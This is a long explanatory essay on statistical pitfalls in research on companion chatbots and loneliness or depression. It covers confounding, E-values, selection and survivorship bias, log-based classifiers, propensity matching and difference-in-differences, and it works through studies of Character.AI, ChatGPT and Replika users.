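Chatbot users are not always the lonelier group. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, conducted between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 were classed as companionship users, meaning that in the past three months they had talked to an AI system for company, to share their day or their feelings, or for reassurance. The other 259 did not use AI or used it only for practical tasks. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, companionship users averaged 5.01 and the others 5.87.

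The users were less lonely even though they had fewer relatives and friends to turn to. Adjusting for those contacts and ten other traits widened the gap in loneliness from 0.86 to 1.24 points. Applying the omitted-variable formula to the published averages and coefficients shows where the extra 0.37 points came from. The last column of the table below is the product γδ.

| Trait | Users | Others | Difference in loneliness that goes with it | Bias if left out |
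|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contacts (scale of 0 to 30) | 14.36 | 16.57 | −0.11 per point | +0.25 |
| Confidence with phone apps (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 2.58 | +0.10 per point | +0.05 |
| Bereaved in the past year | 19.0% | 17.0% | +0.82 | +0.02 |
| Limited in daily activities | 16.1% | 17.0% | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Income below 3,000 yuan a month | 26.8% | 30.9% | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Age, sex, education, household and illness together | | | | +0.06 |

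Bereaved respondents were far lonelier, but bereavement was almost as common among other respondents as among companionship users, so it hardly distorted the comparison. Disability and low income distorted it even less. Most of the bias came from differences in human contacts, and it made companionship use look worse. If companionship use does relieve loneliness, a study that ignored contacts would have understated the benefit.

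There are good reasons to doubt that the 1.24-point gap is a causal effect. If it were, talking to an AI system would reduce loneliness by more than a recent bereavement increases it, since recently bereaved people differed from the rest by 0.82 points. Chen and colleagues had no measure of earlier loneliness, mental health or people's reasons for taking up AI. Cheerful and curious older people may be more willing to chat with a machine. If companionship use had led people to lose some of their human contacts, adjusting for contacts would have removed that harm from the estimate.

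The gap was also wider among people with fewer contacts. It was 1.61 points at the lower quartile of contacts and 0.67 at the upper. The social compensation hypothesis predicts this pattern, but people with many contacts also had less room to differ, because they were less lonely to begin with and scores can't go below 3.

### More use, or use for company?

On Character.AI, the association depended on which kind of use the researchers looked at. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the platform, and some of them also donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. (Zhang, Zhao and Kraut also worked on the study that followed Character.AI users for a year.)

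Users who engaged more intensely reported higher well-being (coefficient 0.27). Users who named companionship as their main purpose, 11.8% of the sample, reported lower well-being than those who named entertainment, productivity or curiosity (−0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). Both figures come from the same regression, so the −0.48 is the estimated difference between people with equally intense use.

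Only two of the seven items in the intensity score concern behaviour. The other five concern feelings about the chatbots and their place in daily life. People in a good mood may feel warmer about most of their hobbies, which could account for some of the 0.27 association. The team got consistent results when they separated behaviour from feelings, but the two were so closely correlated (0.88) that separating them could hardly have changed the results.

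Small social networks are a plausible confounder of the association between companionship use and well-being. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average were about 3 percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, but they did not use the chatbots any more or less intensely. This implies that companionship users had networks about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than other users. Each additional standard deviation of network size was associated with 0.49 higher well-being, so leaving out network size biases the estimate for companionship by roughly −0.14.

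In a regression that included network size but not intensity, the companionship coefficient was −0.22, with an interval that barely excluded zero. By the rough calculation above, including network size accounts for about half of the change from −0.48, and leaving out intensity accounts for much of the rest. It isn't obvious that researchers should hold intensity constant. If wanting company leads people to use chatbots more, intensity is a result of the purpose, and holding it constant makes companionship look worse by removing something that went with higher well-being. But if companionship with chatbots shrinks people's networks, adjusting for network size makes companionship look better than it is.

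Zhang and colleagues also found that companionship went with a larger deficit in well-being when use was more intense. The gap widened because well-being rose with intensity among people with other main purposes, by 0.30 for each standard deviation, but stayed flat among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31, or about zero). The coefficients therefore do not show that heavy companionship users were worse off than light ones. Companionship users who confided more in chatbots did report lower well-being, by about 0.30 for each standard deviation of confiding, perhaps because people in trouble have more to confide.

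Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an announcement from the university's AI institute, described these results in causal terms. It also said that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being, but the coefficients in the preprint show the opposite. An extra standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.36 more well-being for people whose networks were one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 more for people whose networks were one standard deviation above. People with small networks had lower well-being overall, but among them, intense users had higher well-being than light users.

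### Purpose follows need

People who take sleeping pills sleep worse than people who don't, because bad sleepers are the ones who take them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Separating chatbot use by purpose can make this confounding worse. People use chatbots for all sorts of reasons, but those who use them mainly for company probably wanted company before they started.

The Character.AI survey contains a hint of this confounding. When the team counted anyone who described a chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner" as a companionship user, rather than only people who named companionship as their main purpose, these users made up 51.0% of the sample and the coefficient was −0.32 instead of −0.48. The weaker association would be expected if the people who name companionship as their main purpose are those who need it most, but also if companionship does harm and those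 people get more of it.

The Chinese student survey in *Beyond Frequency* allows a rough check for confounding, because depressive symptoms had a slightly stronger link with using AI for programming (0.057) than with using it for companionship (0.039). It's hard to see why debugging with an AI tool would be worse for a student's mood than confiding in one. More likely, students who program differ from other students, perhaps in their courses or workload. If such differences can produce the programming coefficient, they can also produce the smaller one for companionship. The companionship coefficient shrank when the team added anxiety about being without AI and two measures of AI skills to the model, but this may be over-adjustment, because that anxiety could be a result of companionship use.

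Measures of dependence have the same weakness. Among the companionship users in Guangzhou, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, whereas how often people used AI was not clearly associated with loneliness. People who are seldom upset have little reason to agree with one of the scale's items, "When I feel upset, I rely on talking with AI to calm myself".

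Separate results for each purpose are still worth having, because if some uses help and others harm, an average over all use can be near zero and hide both effects. But the results don't show what would happen if a lonely person switched from companionship to trivia games, because the people who already play trivia games are not lonely people who switched.

The studies in Guangzhou and on Character.AI may not contradict each other, because their comparison groups differed. In Guangzhou, the comparison group was older people who did not use AI for company, many of whom may not have used it at all. On Character.AI, it was other users of the same app, who were mostly there for fun. Companionship users could be less lonely than the first group and less happy than the second, regardless of how the chatbots affected them.

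### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Researchers cannot calculate γδ for a confounder that a survey did not measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the whole association. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value for this purpose. The E-value is a risk ratio, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond the traits already adjusted for, to explain the association away.

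Let p be the ratio by which the confounder raises the risk of the outcome, and let q be how many times as common it is among exposed people as among the rest. The most that such a confounder can inflate a risk ratio is by a factor of

B = p·q / (p + q − 1)

To find the E-value, set p and q to the same number, E, and set B to the observed risk ratio, RR. This gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and therefore

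E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The American survey reported an odds ratio of 1.29. An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when the outcome is rare, but over a quarter of respondents scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. For outcomes that occur in 15% or more of people, Inoue and colleagues advise taking the square root of the odds ratio, which here is about 1.14. The E-value is then 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14), or about 1.53. For the lower end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 1.15, it is about 1.35.

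The square root is an approximation. The actual risk ratio is closer to 1.20 (about 31% versus 25.9%), which gives an E-value of about 1.7. Without correction, the E-value would be 1.9, which overstates how robust the association is to confounding.

A confounder associated with both daily use and depression by risk ratios of about 1.5 could explain the whole association between them. Associations of that size with AI use are common. Graduate degrees were twice as common among daily users as among the other respondents, and high incomes were 1.9 times as common. Earlier psychiatric illness could easily raise the risk of present depression by a factor of much more than 1.5. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. To explain that association, a confounder would need risk ratios of about 7.2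 with both formula feeding and death (the E-value), and few confounders are that strong.

An E-value describes the worst case, so a confounder of that strength might still fall short. Suppose that an earlier psychiatric diagnosis triples the risk of scoring 10 or more. By the formula for B, it could explain a risk ratio of 1.14 if it were only 1.22 times as common among daily users. For a confounder that people either have or don't have, Inoue and colleagues give a formula for the actual bias:

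bias = (P1 × (p − 1) + 1) / (P0 × (p − 1) + 1)

P1 and P0 are the shares of exposed and unexposed people who have the confounder. If 24.4% of daily users and 20% of other respondents had a past diagnosis, the bias would be only 1.06. For the bias to reach 1.14, the share among daily users would have to be nearly 30%. A gap of ten percentage points is quite possible, but nobody has measured the gap in this sample.

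The same method can show how much confounding could hide a harm. If daily use really multiplied the risk of depression by 1.5, a confounder that made users look healthier, as wealth does, would need risk ratios of about 2 with both use and depression to lower the observed figure to 1.14.

### The dispute over E-values

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) objected that the E-value adds no information because it rises almost linearly with the estimate it is calculated from. They also argued that it can rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that no general rule can determine which values are small enough to worry about.

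VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, agreed that the E-value is only a transformation of the estimate. They defended reporting it because few readers can do the conversion in their heads, and without it they have little sense of how much confounding a result could withstand. That seems right for the American survey. An odds ratio of 1.29 from more than 20,000 people sounds solid, but less so once readers know that a confounder associated with both chatbot use and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.5 could explain it away.

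The critics have a better case about how researchers use the E-value. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined 87 papers that reported E-values and paired 69 of them with papers from the same journals that reported none. Of the 69 with E-values, 44 said confounding was unlikely to affect their conclusions, yet their E-values overlapped with those of papers that acknowledged it might. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, replied that researchers should name the confounders they suspect, compare the E-value with the strength of the traits they measured, and also report it for the confidence limit. They added that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

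In their guidelines, VanderWeele and Mathur warn that a study missing three or four important known confounders probably cannot give a reasonable estimate of the effect, even if its E-value is large. The American survey lacked data on earlier psychiatric illness, social isolation, bereavement and job loss, and its E-value was small.

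## Selection into the sample, and what platform data record

Bashir and colleagues point out that the way people enter a study can distort its estimates even after researchers have adjusted for every confounder. In the worst case, recruitment alone creates a strong association between two unrelated variables.

Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 20% are lonely, 20% are heavy chatbot users, and the two traits are unrelated. A researcher advertises a study of AI and loneliness. The topic appeals to both groups, so 30% of people who are lonely, heavy users or both join, compared with 5% of everyone else.

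| | In the town | Share who join | In the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely heavy users | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Other heavy users | 1,600 | 30% | 480 |
| Lonely people who are not heavy users | 1,600 | 30% | 480 |
| Neither | 6,400 | 5% | 320 |

In the study, 120 of the 600 heavy users (20%) are lonely, compared with 480 of the 800 other participants (60%). Heavy use appears to protect strongly against loneliness, although in the town 20% of both groups are lonely. Being in the study is a collider, like membership of the online forum described earlier. Participants who are not heavy users mostly joined because they were lonely.

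Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, noted that researchers generally accept that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong prevalence, but often assume that it preserves associations. Here the sample distorts both the association and the prevalence of loneliness, which is 43% among participants. The researcher also can't claim that the result at least holds for the participants. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes such associations as properties of the sample and not of the individuals in it. For example, if one of the 600 heavy users gave up chatbots, his risk of loneliness would not triple.

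### When selection does no harm

The size of the distortion depends on four joining rates. Let sLH be the rate among lonely heavy users, sL among other lonely people, sH among other heavy users, and sN among people who are neither. Then

odds ratio in the study = odds ratio in the town × (sLH × sN) / (sL × sH)

In the example, the last factor is (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.30), or one sixth, so a true odds ratio of 1 becomes 0.17.

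The factor equals 1, and selection does not change the odds ratio, if people join at random or if joining depends only on use or only on loneliness. The same is true if use and loneliness each multiply the chance of joining independently. Suppose that heavy use triples the chance, loneliness doubles it, and the two together multiply it by six. The joining rates might then be 5% for people who are neither lonely nor heavy users, 10% for those who are only lonely, 15% for those who are only heavy users, and 30% for those who are both. At these rates, a third of the heavy users in the study are lonely, and so are a third of the others. The study overstates how common loneliness is, but it finds no false link between loneliness and heavy chatbot use.

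Researchers can't establish this just by checking that their advertisement mentions neither chatbots nor loneliness. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, selecting on variables that are merely correlated with the exposure and the outcome can have the same effect as selecting on the exposure and outcome themselves. A study that recruits from a bereavement group and a programming forum has much the same problem as one that recruits lonely people and chatbot enthusiasts.

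Selection can make heavy users look worse off, as they do in the American survey, only if the factor is above 1. A small difference in response rates is enough. If 7.75% of contented daily users answer a survey and 10% of everyone else does, the factor is 1.29, the same as the survey's adjusted odds ratio. Nobody knows whether contented daily users were less willing to answer.

### People who are missing before recruitment starts

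Most studies of companion chatbots include only people who use them, and taking up a chatbot can be a collider. Perhaps some people join Character.AI because they are lonely and others because they love role-play. Among users, the role-players will then be less lonely than average, even if the two traits are unrelated in the population. If the role-players are also the most intense users, intense use will be associated with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues found such an association in their survey of 1,131 users, and it could have arisen this way even if the chatbots did not improve anyone's well-being.

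Selection also occurs when users leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion app, which makes 300 of them less lonely, makes another 300 lonelier by the same amount, and doesn't affect the other 400. If 80% of the people it helped stay, along with 20% of those it harmed and half of those it didn't affect, the 500 remaining users include 240 who are better off and 60 who are worse off. But people may instead quit once they feel better, while those who feel worse can't stop. If the 80% and 20% rates are swapped, 60 of the remaining users are better off and 240 are worse off. The average effect on everyone who started is zero in both cases, but a survey of current users would find a benefit in the first and harm in the second. This is survivorship bias, and researchers can't tell its direction without finding the people who left.

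Eligibility rules often make selection bias worse. The Character.AI survey was open only to people who had used the platform for over a month and talked to at least three different chatbots, which excludes anyone who tried one companion and deleted the app within a week. Half of the respondents had used the platform for more than a year.

Volunteering also affects who ends up in a sample. *Digital Companionship* (2025) recruited users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, through social media groups for fans of each and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey took a median of 40 minutes. Members of a Replika fan group who complete a survey that long are probably fonder of the app than most people who have downloaded it.

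### The 237 who donated their chats

Zhang and colleagues started with 2,836 people who enrolled on Prolific. Of these, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 finished the survey. The team then offered $20 to anyone who would also donate their Character.AI chats, and 237 did, about one in five. Donors had to install a browser extension and upload a file, and could choose which conversations to share.

In a model of donation that included ten traits, respondents with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were more intense users. Those who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate. The accompanying text describes donors as more intense users, but the table shows the opposite sign.

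To correct for this, the team used a Heckman selection model, which consists of two equations:

W = β·X + u

a person donates if γ·Z + v > 0

W is well-being, X is the variables that might explain it, such as the share of a person's chats about companionship, and Z is the recorded traits that predict donation. u and v are the unrecorded factors that affect well-being and donation, respectively. If unhappy people are more eager to help with research on chatbots, u and v are negatively correlated, and donors are unhappier than their recorded traits suggest. An ordinary regression on donors would then be biased.

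The first step uses all 1,131 respondents to estimate each person's chance of donating from Z. The second step works out how strong each donor's unrecorded reasons must have been. If someone with a 10% chance donated anyway, those reasons were probably strong, whereas someone with a 40% chance needed less of a push. If v follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), its average among donors with the same traits is

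λ = φ(γ·Z) / Φ(γ·Z)

where Φ(γ·Z) is the chance of donating and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. λ is 1.75 for a 10% chance and 0.97 for a 40% chance. The third step is a regression of well-being on X and λ among the donors. If the coefficient on λ is −0.5, donors with a 10% chance score about 0.9 points lower than their traits suggest, and those with a 40% chance about 0.5 points lower. With λ in the regression, the other coefficients should be free of the bias.

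The weak point is that λ is calculated from Z. To separate its influence from that of X, researchers need something in Z that affects donation but not well-being. If the team had randomly offered some people $10 and others $40, the amount would have changed who donated without changing their well-being. But everyone was offered the same $20, and the donation equation contained only gender, age, relationship status and time on the platform, all of which are also in the equation for well-being. λ is therefore a nonlinear function of variables already in that equation. Its influence can be separated from theirs only through the nonlinearity, whose shape comes from the assumption that u and v are jointly normal.

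In the full sample, the published interval for the intercept (the baseline level of well-being) ran from 4.41 to 4.95. In the donor model it ran from 0.61 to 6.71, about eleven times as wide, although the smaller number of people should only have roughly doubled the width.

The survey also allows a better check of the correction, because the team knew the intensity of use and the well-being of all 1,131 people. In the full sample, more intense use went with higher well-being (coefficient 0.29, interval 0.21 to 0.37). If the correction had worked, the donor model should have given a similar coefficient, but it gave −0.08 (−0.27 to 0.12). The two models measured companionship differently, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. The donor model also produced the study's only estimate based on what people wrote, in which those with a larger share of companionship chats had lower well-being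 (−0.27). This estimate has the same sign as the survey-based results, but it is weak confirmation because the same model failed to reproduce the full-sample result for intensity.

### Who answers the second survey

Studies that follow people over time lose many of them. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users after a year, and the emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues kept 16.3% of its sample. Of the 2,539 people recruited for a randomised study by MIT and OpenAI, 981 completed it.

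A low response rate does not by itself bias an association. The formula for joining a study also applies to staying in it, so bias depends on whether the combination of use and outcome affects who stays. Suppose that heavy use raises the odds of becoming lonely by a factor of 1.6, but only 25% of the heavy users who become lonely answer the second survey, compared with 40% of everyone else. The observed odds ratio is then 1.6 × 0.25 / 0.40 = 1, and the harm disappears from the results. Researchers can't detect this by comparing the first-survey answers of people who stayed and people who left, because it depends on who became lonely after that survey.

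### What a log leaves out

Companies that run chatbots can avoid some of these losses because they already have every user's messages. Their logs record when people wrote, what they wrote and what the chatbot replied. The logs cover only people who use the service, so researchers can't use them alone to compare users with non-users. If a woman stops using ChatGPT in June, she may have met someone, switched to Claude or gone into hospital, and the log will look the same in each case.

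Researchers outside the companies can ask users to request their chat histories and share them. Karnam, Weber and Gummadi (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 825,000 ChatGPT interactions from 300 people who used their right under European law to a copy of their data. Over time, these people used ChatGPT for more purposes, including mental health, and more often treated it as a companion.

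In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) also found growth in use. They studied 140,834 messages that 52 American donors had sent since December 2022, and a typical donor sent twice as many messages each year as the year before. Donors also asked the chatbot to interpret, judge or decide for them, instead of helping them do so, in a rising share of their personal questions. The team checked that this share rose within individuals and not simply because new donors had different habits.

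Donated histories, however, have their own survivorship problem. Cheng and colleagues' participants had to be regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, with more than 50 past conversations. Anyone who confided in ChatGPT in 2023 but had since lost interest was ineligible. The histories of current regular users will tend to show growth, even if as many other people have stopped.

### OpenAI's study of its own users

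*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to connect logs with what users report about themselves. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

Starting in late 2024, the researchers assembled two groups of users. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on at least one day joined the "power users" and stayed in that group from then on. The control group was a random sample of voice users. To protect privacy, a language model classified the conversations and no person read them. The model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or ChatGPT was using a pet name. Across the project,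 the researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited control users and power users to answer 11 questions. The team received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users, and linked them to the users' accounts. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

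Emotional use was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 power users who wrote mostly in English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers in under 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Since power users triggered the classifiers more than control users did, such people must be even rarer among voice users in general. An average over all users could easily miss a serious effect on them.

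The linked data contain few of these people. Only about 400 users had both answered the survey and written mostly in English. If they resembled the 6,000, the top tenth would be about 40 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers work but is little evidence about well-being. None of the 11 survey questions asked how lonely or depressed people were. The closest asked whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with others, which requires users to judge cause and effect themselves.

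Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their responses are open to selection bias because users chose whether to answer. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. ChatGPT did not record basic facts such as gender. Some users' conversations became more emotional over the period, but the team could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives were responsible.

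More users showed flat or falling rates of emotional conversation than rising ones. The rule for choosing power users may partly explain this, because it selected people on a day when they used ChatGPT unusually heavily. If that day came during a bad week, their later conversations would become calmer without any help from ChatGPT. The researchers note that the rule may have biased some of the behaviour they observed.

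Voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. The gap did not clearly reappear when the accompanying trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so the researchers suggested that people who want emotional conversations choose voice.

### Reading distress from chats

When logs come without a questionnaire, researchers may use a classifier to infer who is lonely. It can detect loneliness only in people who write about it, and how people use the chatbot affects whether they do. Suppose that 20% of companionship users and 20% of people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets are lonely. If 60% of the lonely people in the first group mention it, and 5% in the second, even a classifier that made no errors would find loneliness in 12% of companionship users and 1% of spreadsheet users, although the two groups are equally lonely.

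One of OpenAI's classifiers checks whether the user is turning to the chatbot "for companionship or to alleviate feelings of loneliness", and counts calling the chatbot a friend as a sign. This is a reasonable way to find emotional use, which was the classifier's purpose. But it would be useless as a measure of loneliness in a study of companionship, because the two would be associated by definition.

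The amount people write matters as well. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a conversation counts as lonely when any message is flagged, about 5% of five-message conversations will count by mistake, and nearly 40% of fifty-message ones. Heavy users who have long conversations will seem lonelier. Phang and colleagues recognised the problem, which affected their analysis of the trial's conversations, and tested a correction. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, they calculated the chance that a random draw of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

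adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. The formula makes long and short conversations comparable. The overall pattern remained, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others'.

The chatbot's behaviour can also affect the measurement. If an update makes ChatGPT ask more often how people are feeling, more of them will tell it, and distress will appear to rise on the day of the update.

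### Depression scores beside 187,093 conversations

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, measured the outcome with a questionnaire instead of a classifier. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also filled in the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. Of these people, 195 scored 10 or more.

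Only 5.7% of conversations by people with high scores were about mental health, compared with 3.1% for people with lower scores. People with high scores also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% compared with 9.7%). The questionnaire covers the past two weeks, and 128 of the 766 people had no conversations in that time, so no classifier could have detected how they felt.

The team also tried to predict from people's writing who had a high score. The best model had an AUROC of 0.591. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with a high score above a randomly chosen person without one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At its standard setting, the model would have found about 95 of the 195 people with high scores and wrongly flagged about 184 others. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that it was too weak for screening. If a study used such a model to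 measure depression, its results would mostly reflect something else.

The histories record how much people used ChatGPT, so nobody had to remember it. The median number of conversations was 101 for people with high depression scores and 106 for the rest. Depressed users differed in what they talked about and when, but they started conversations about as often as other users. This doesn't contradict the American survey, because that survey compared daily users with people who never used AI, while Sehgal and colleagues admitted only people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The study can't establish whether ChatGPT affected anyone's mood, because the histories mostly predate the questionnaire and the team measured symptoms only once.

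### What people say they do

Most research on chatbots and loneliness depends on people's reports of their own use, and these are often wrong. Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 donors which of eight kinds of personal request they made most often, and only 12 named the kind that a classifier found most often in their chats. They underestimated how often they asked the chatbot to tell them what to think or do. Some of the mismatch may be because donors understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, although 92% agreed afterwards that the report on their chats was accurate.

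In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment with simple tasks, people predicted they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but the actual rate was 47%.

People sometimes overestimate their use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their data. About 60% were roughly right about time spent, and almost all of the others overestimated it. When asked how often they opened the app, 74% were roughly right, and two thirds of the rest underestimated. Surveys that ask about minutes and those that ask about days per week may therefore be wrong in opposite directions.

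Errors in reported use that are unrelated to mood usually weaken the association between reported use and loneliness or depression. Sehgal and colleagues could test whether depressed people overestimate their use of ChatGPT, as Ferguson suspected, because they have participants' self-reported frequency of use, chat histories and depression scores.

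## Matching and weighting users who look alike

Regression adjusts for recorded traits through a formula, which produces an estimate even where there is hardly anyone to compare. If a survey contains two heavy chatbot users over 80, the model estimates how they would feel without the chatbot mostly by extending a pattern from younger people. With matching and weighting, researchers instead compare how users are doing with how similar non-users are doing.

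Researchers could match users on two or three traits by hand, comparing retired women in cities who use chatbots with retired women in cities who don't. But twenty yes-or-no traits make over a million combinations, so most users would have no exact counterpart. The usual solution is the propensity score, which reduces all the recorded traits to one number.

### From a score to a comparison

The propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with given traits is a user. In symbols, e(X) = P(A = 1 | X), where A is 1 for users and X stands for the traits. Researchers usually estimate it with a logistic regression:

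log( e / (1 − e) ) = b0 + b1·age + b2·income + …

*Evolution of Experience of Care of Patients with and without Chronic Diseases*, a study of a healthcare reform in Québec, used seven predictors in its model, including age, education and existing illnesses. Researchers build this kind of model without using the outcome, so they can keep improving it without knowing whether their changes will make chatbots look good or bad.

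People with the same propensity score can differ. A young programmer and a widow who lives alone may both have a 30% chance of being heavy users, for different reasons. But if the model is right, then among people with a score of 0.3, the heavy users include the same proportions of programmers and widows as the others do.

Researchers can then match each user to the non-user with the closest score. They can also stratify, sorting everyone into bands of similar scores and comparing users with non-users inside each band. A third option is to keep everyone and give some people more weight than others. In the invented population below, chatbot use adds exactly 0.5 points to everyone's score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

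| Propensity score | Users | Non-users | Users' average PHQ-9 | Non-users' average PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The 600 users average 8.0 and the 1,400 non-users average 6.1, a gap of 1.9 points. Within each band the gap is 0.5 points, which is the true effect. The other 1.4 points arise because most users belong to the band whose members are more depressed whether or not they use chatbots.

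Weighting gives the same answer. To estimate the effect on users, researchers give each non-user a weight of e / (1 − e), which is 0.11 in the lower band and 1 in the upper. The 900 non-users in the lower band then count as 100 people and the 500 in the upper band as 500, the same mix as the users. Their weighted average is 7.5, half a point below the users' 8.0.

Before comparing outcomes, researchers check whether the two groups have become alike, usually with the standardised mean difference of each trait:

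(average among users − average among non-users) / standard deviation

*Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) calculates the standardised difference by dividing the difference between the two groups' means by the square root of the average of their variances before matching. In the American survey by Perlis and colleagues, for example, 34.2% of daily AI users and 18.3% of other respondents had household incomes of at least $100,000, a standardised difference of 0.37. Many researchers want a standardised difference below 0.1 for every trait, and some accept 0.25. A p-value would be a poor substitute because it can rise, making the groups look better matched, simply because matching has made the sample smaller.

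If the balance is poor, researchers change the model and try again. *Statistical matching for conservation science* notes that matching usually reduces the differences without eliminating them, so researchers often run a regression on the matched sample to adjust for those that remain.

### What matching can't fix

Matching requires the same assumption as regression, that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone uses a chatbot must be unrelated to how they would have felt without it. Suppose two 40-year-old men have the same job, income and education, but one has downloaded a companion app because his marriage just ended. If the survey didn't ask about marriage, the men will appear well matched, and the balance check won't detect this difference.

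These methods also require overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the analysis has some chance of being a user and some of being a non-user. If 99 programmers in 100 use AI every day, the remaining one gets a weight of 99, and one bad week for that person could move the whole estimate. Researchers often drop people with such extreme scores, but then their result no longer applies to programmers. This problem will probably get worse as AI spreads and people who never use it become more unusual.

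The exposure must also be well defined. If it is "uses AI several times a week", even a perfectly matched comparison averages the effects of doing spreadsheet work with a chatbot and confiding in one every night, and the result may not describe either use.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

When researchers have data from before and after people started using a chatbot, they can compare changes. This is called difference-in-differences:

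(users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

If users' average PHQ-9 score goes from 9.0 to 9.5 while non-users' goes from 6.0 to 6.3, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2 points. The subtraction removes the three-point gap at the start, along with the effect of anything that makes users permanently more depressed than non-users. This is an advantage over matching because it works even if nobody measured those factors.

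In exchange, researchers have to assume parallel trends, meaning that without the chatbot, users' average would have changed by the same amount as non-users' did. This assumption fails for the divorced man because his mood was about to get worse with or without the app, while his married counterpart's was not. Researchers can check whether the two groups' averages changed by the same amount before chatbot use began, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

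*Statistical matching for conservation science* reports that combining matching with difference-in-differences tends to give more accurate estimates than either method alone. However, matching on earlier values of the outcome itself can bias the estimate. Suppose that 4% of what future Replika users post online each year is about loneliness, compared with 2% for other people. Neither group changes, so a plain difference-in-differences correctly gives zero. Now suppose the researchers pick only non-users who also posted 4% last year. Many of them were having an unusually bad year, and next year they might fall back to 3%. The users stay at 4%, so the estimate becomes 0 − (−1), a harm of one percentage point, even though Replika had no effect.

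Matching on earlier outcomes can introduce bias through regression to the mean. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) shows algebraically that this happens if parallel trends held before matching. In the simulations in *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group*, matching on earlier outcomes did worse than not matching at all. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to do it anyway, because earlier outcomes can stand in for an unrecorded trait that is making the groups' outcomes diverge, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out.

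### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to users of Replika, a companion app. They collected 47,923 posts from the Reddit forum r/replika and looked for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep". They found 3,451 active users and included 1,984 of them in the matched analysis. They also collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

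The three comparison groups were people who used chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who used AI assistants like Amazon's Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI. The last group had no first chatbot post, so the team gave its 10,055 members made-up start dates with the same spread over time as the real ones.

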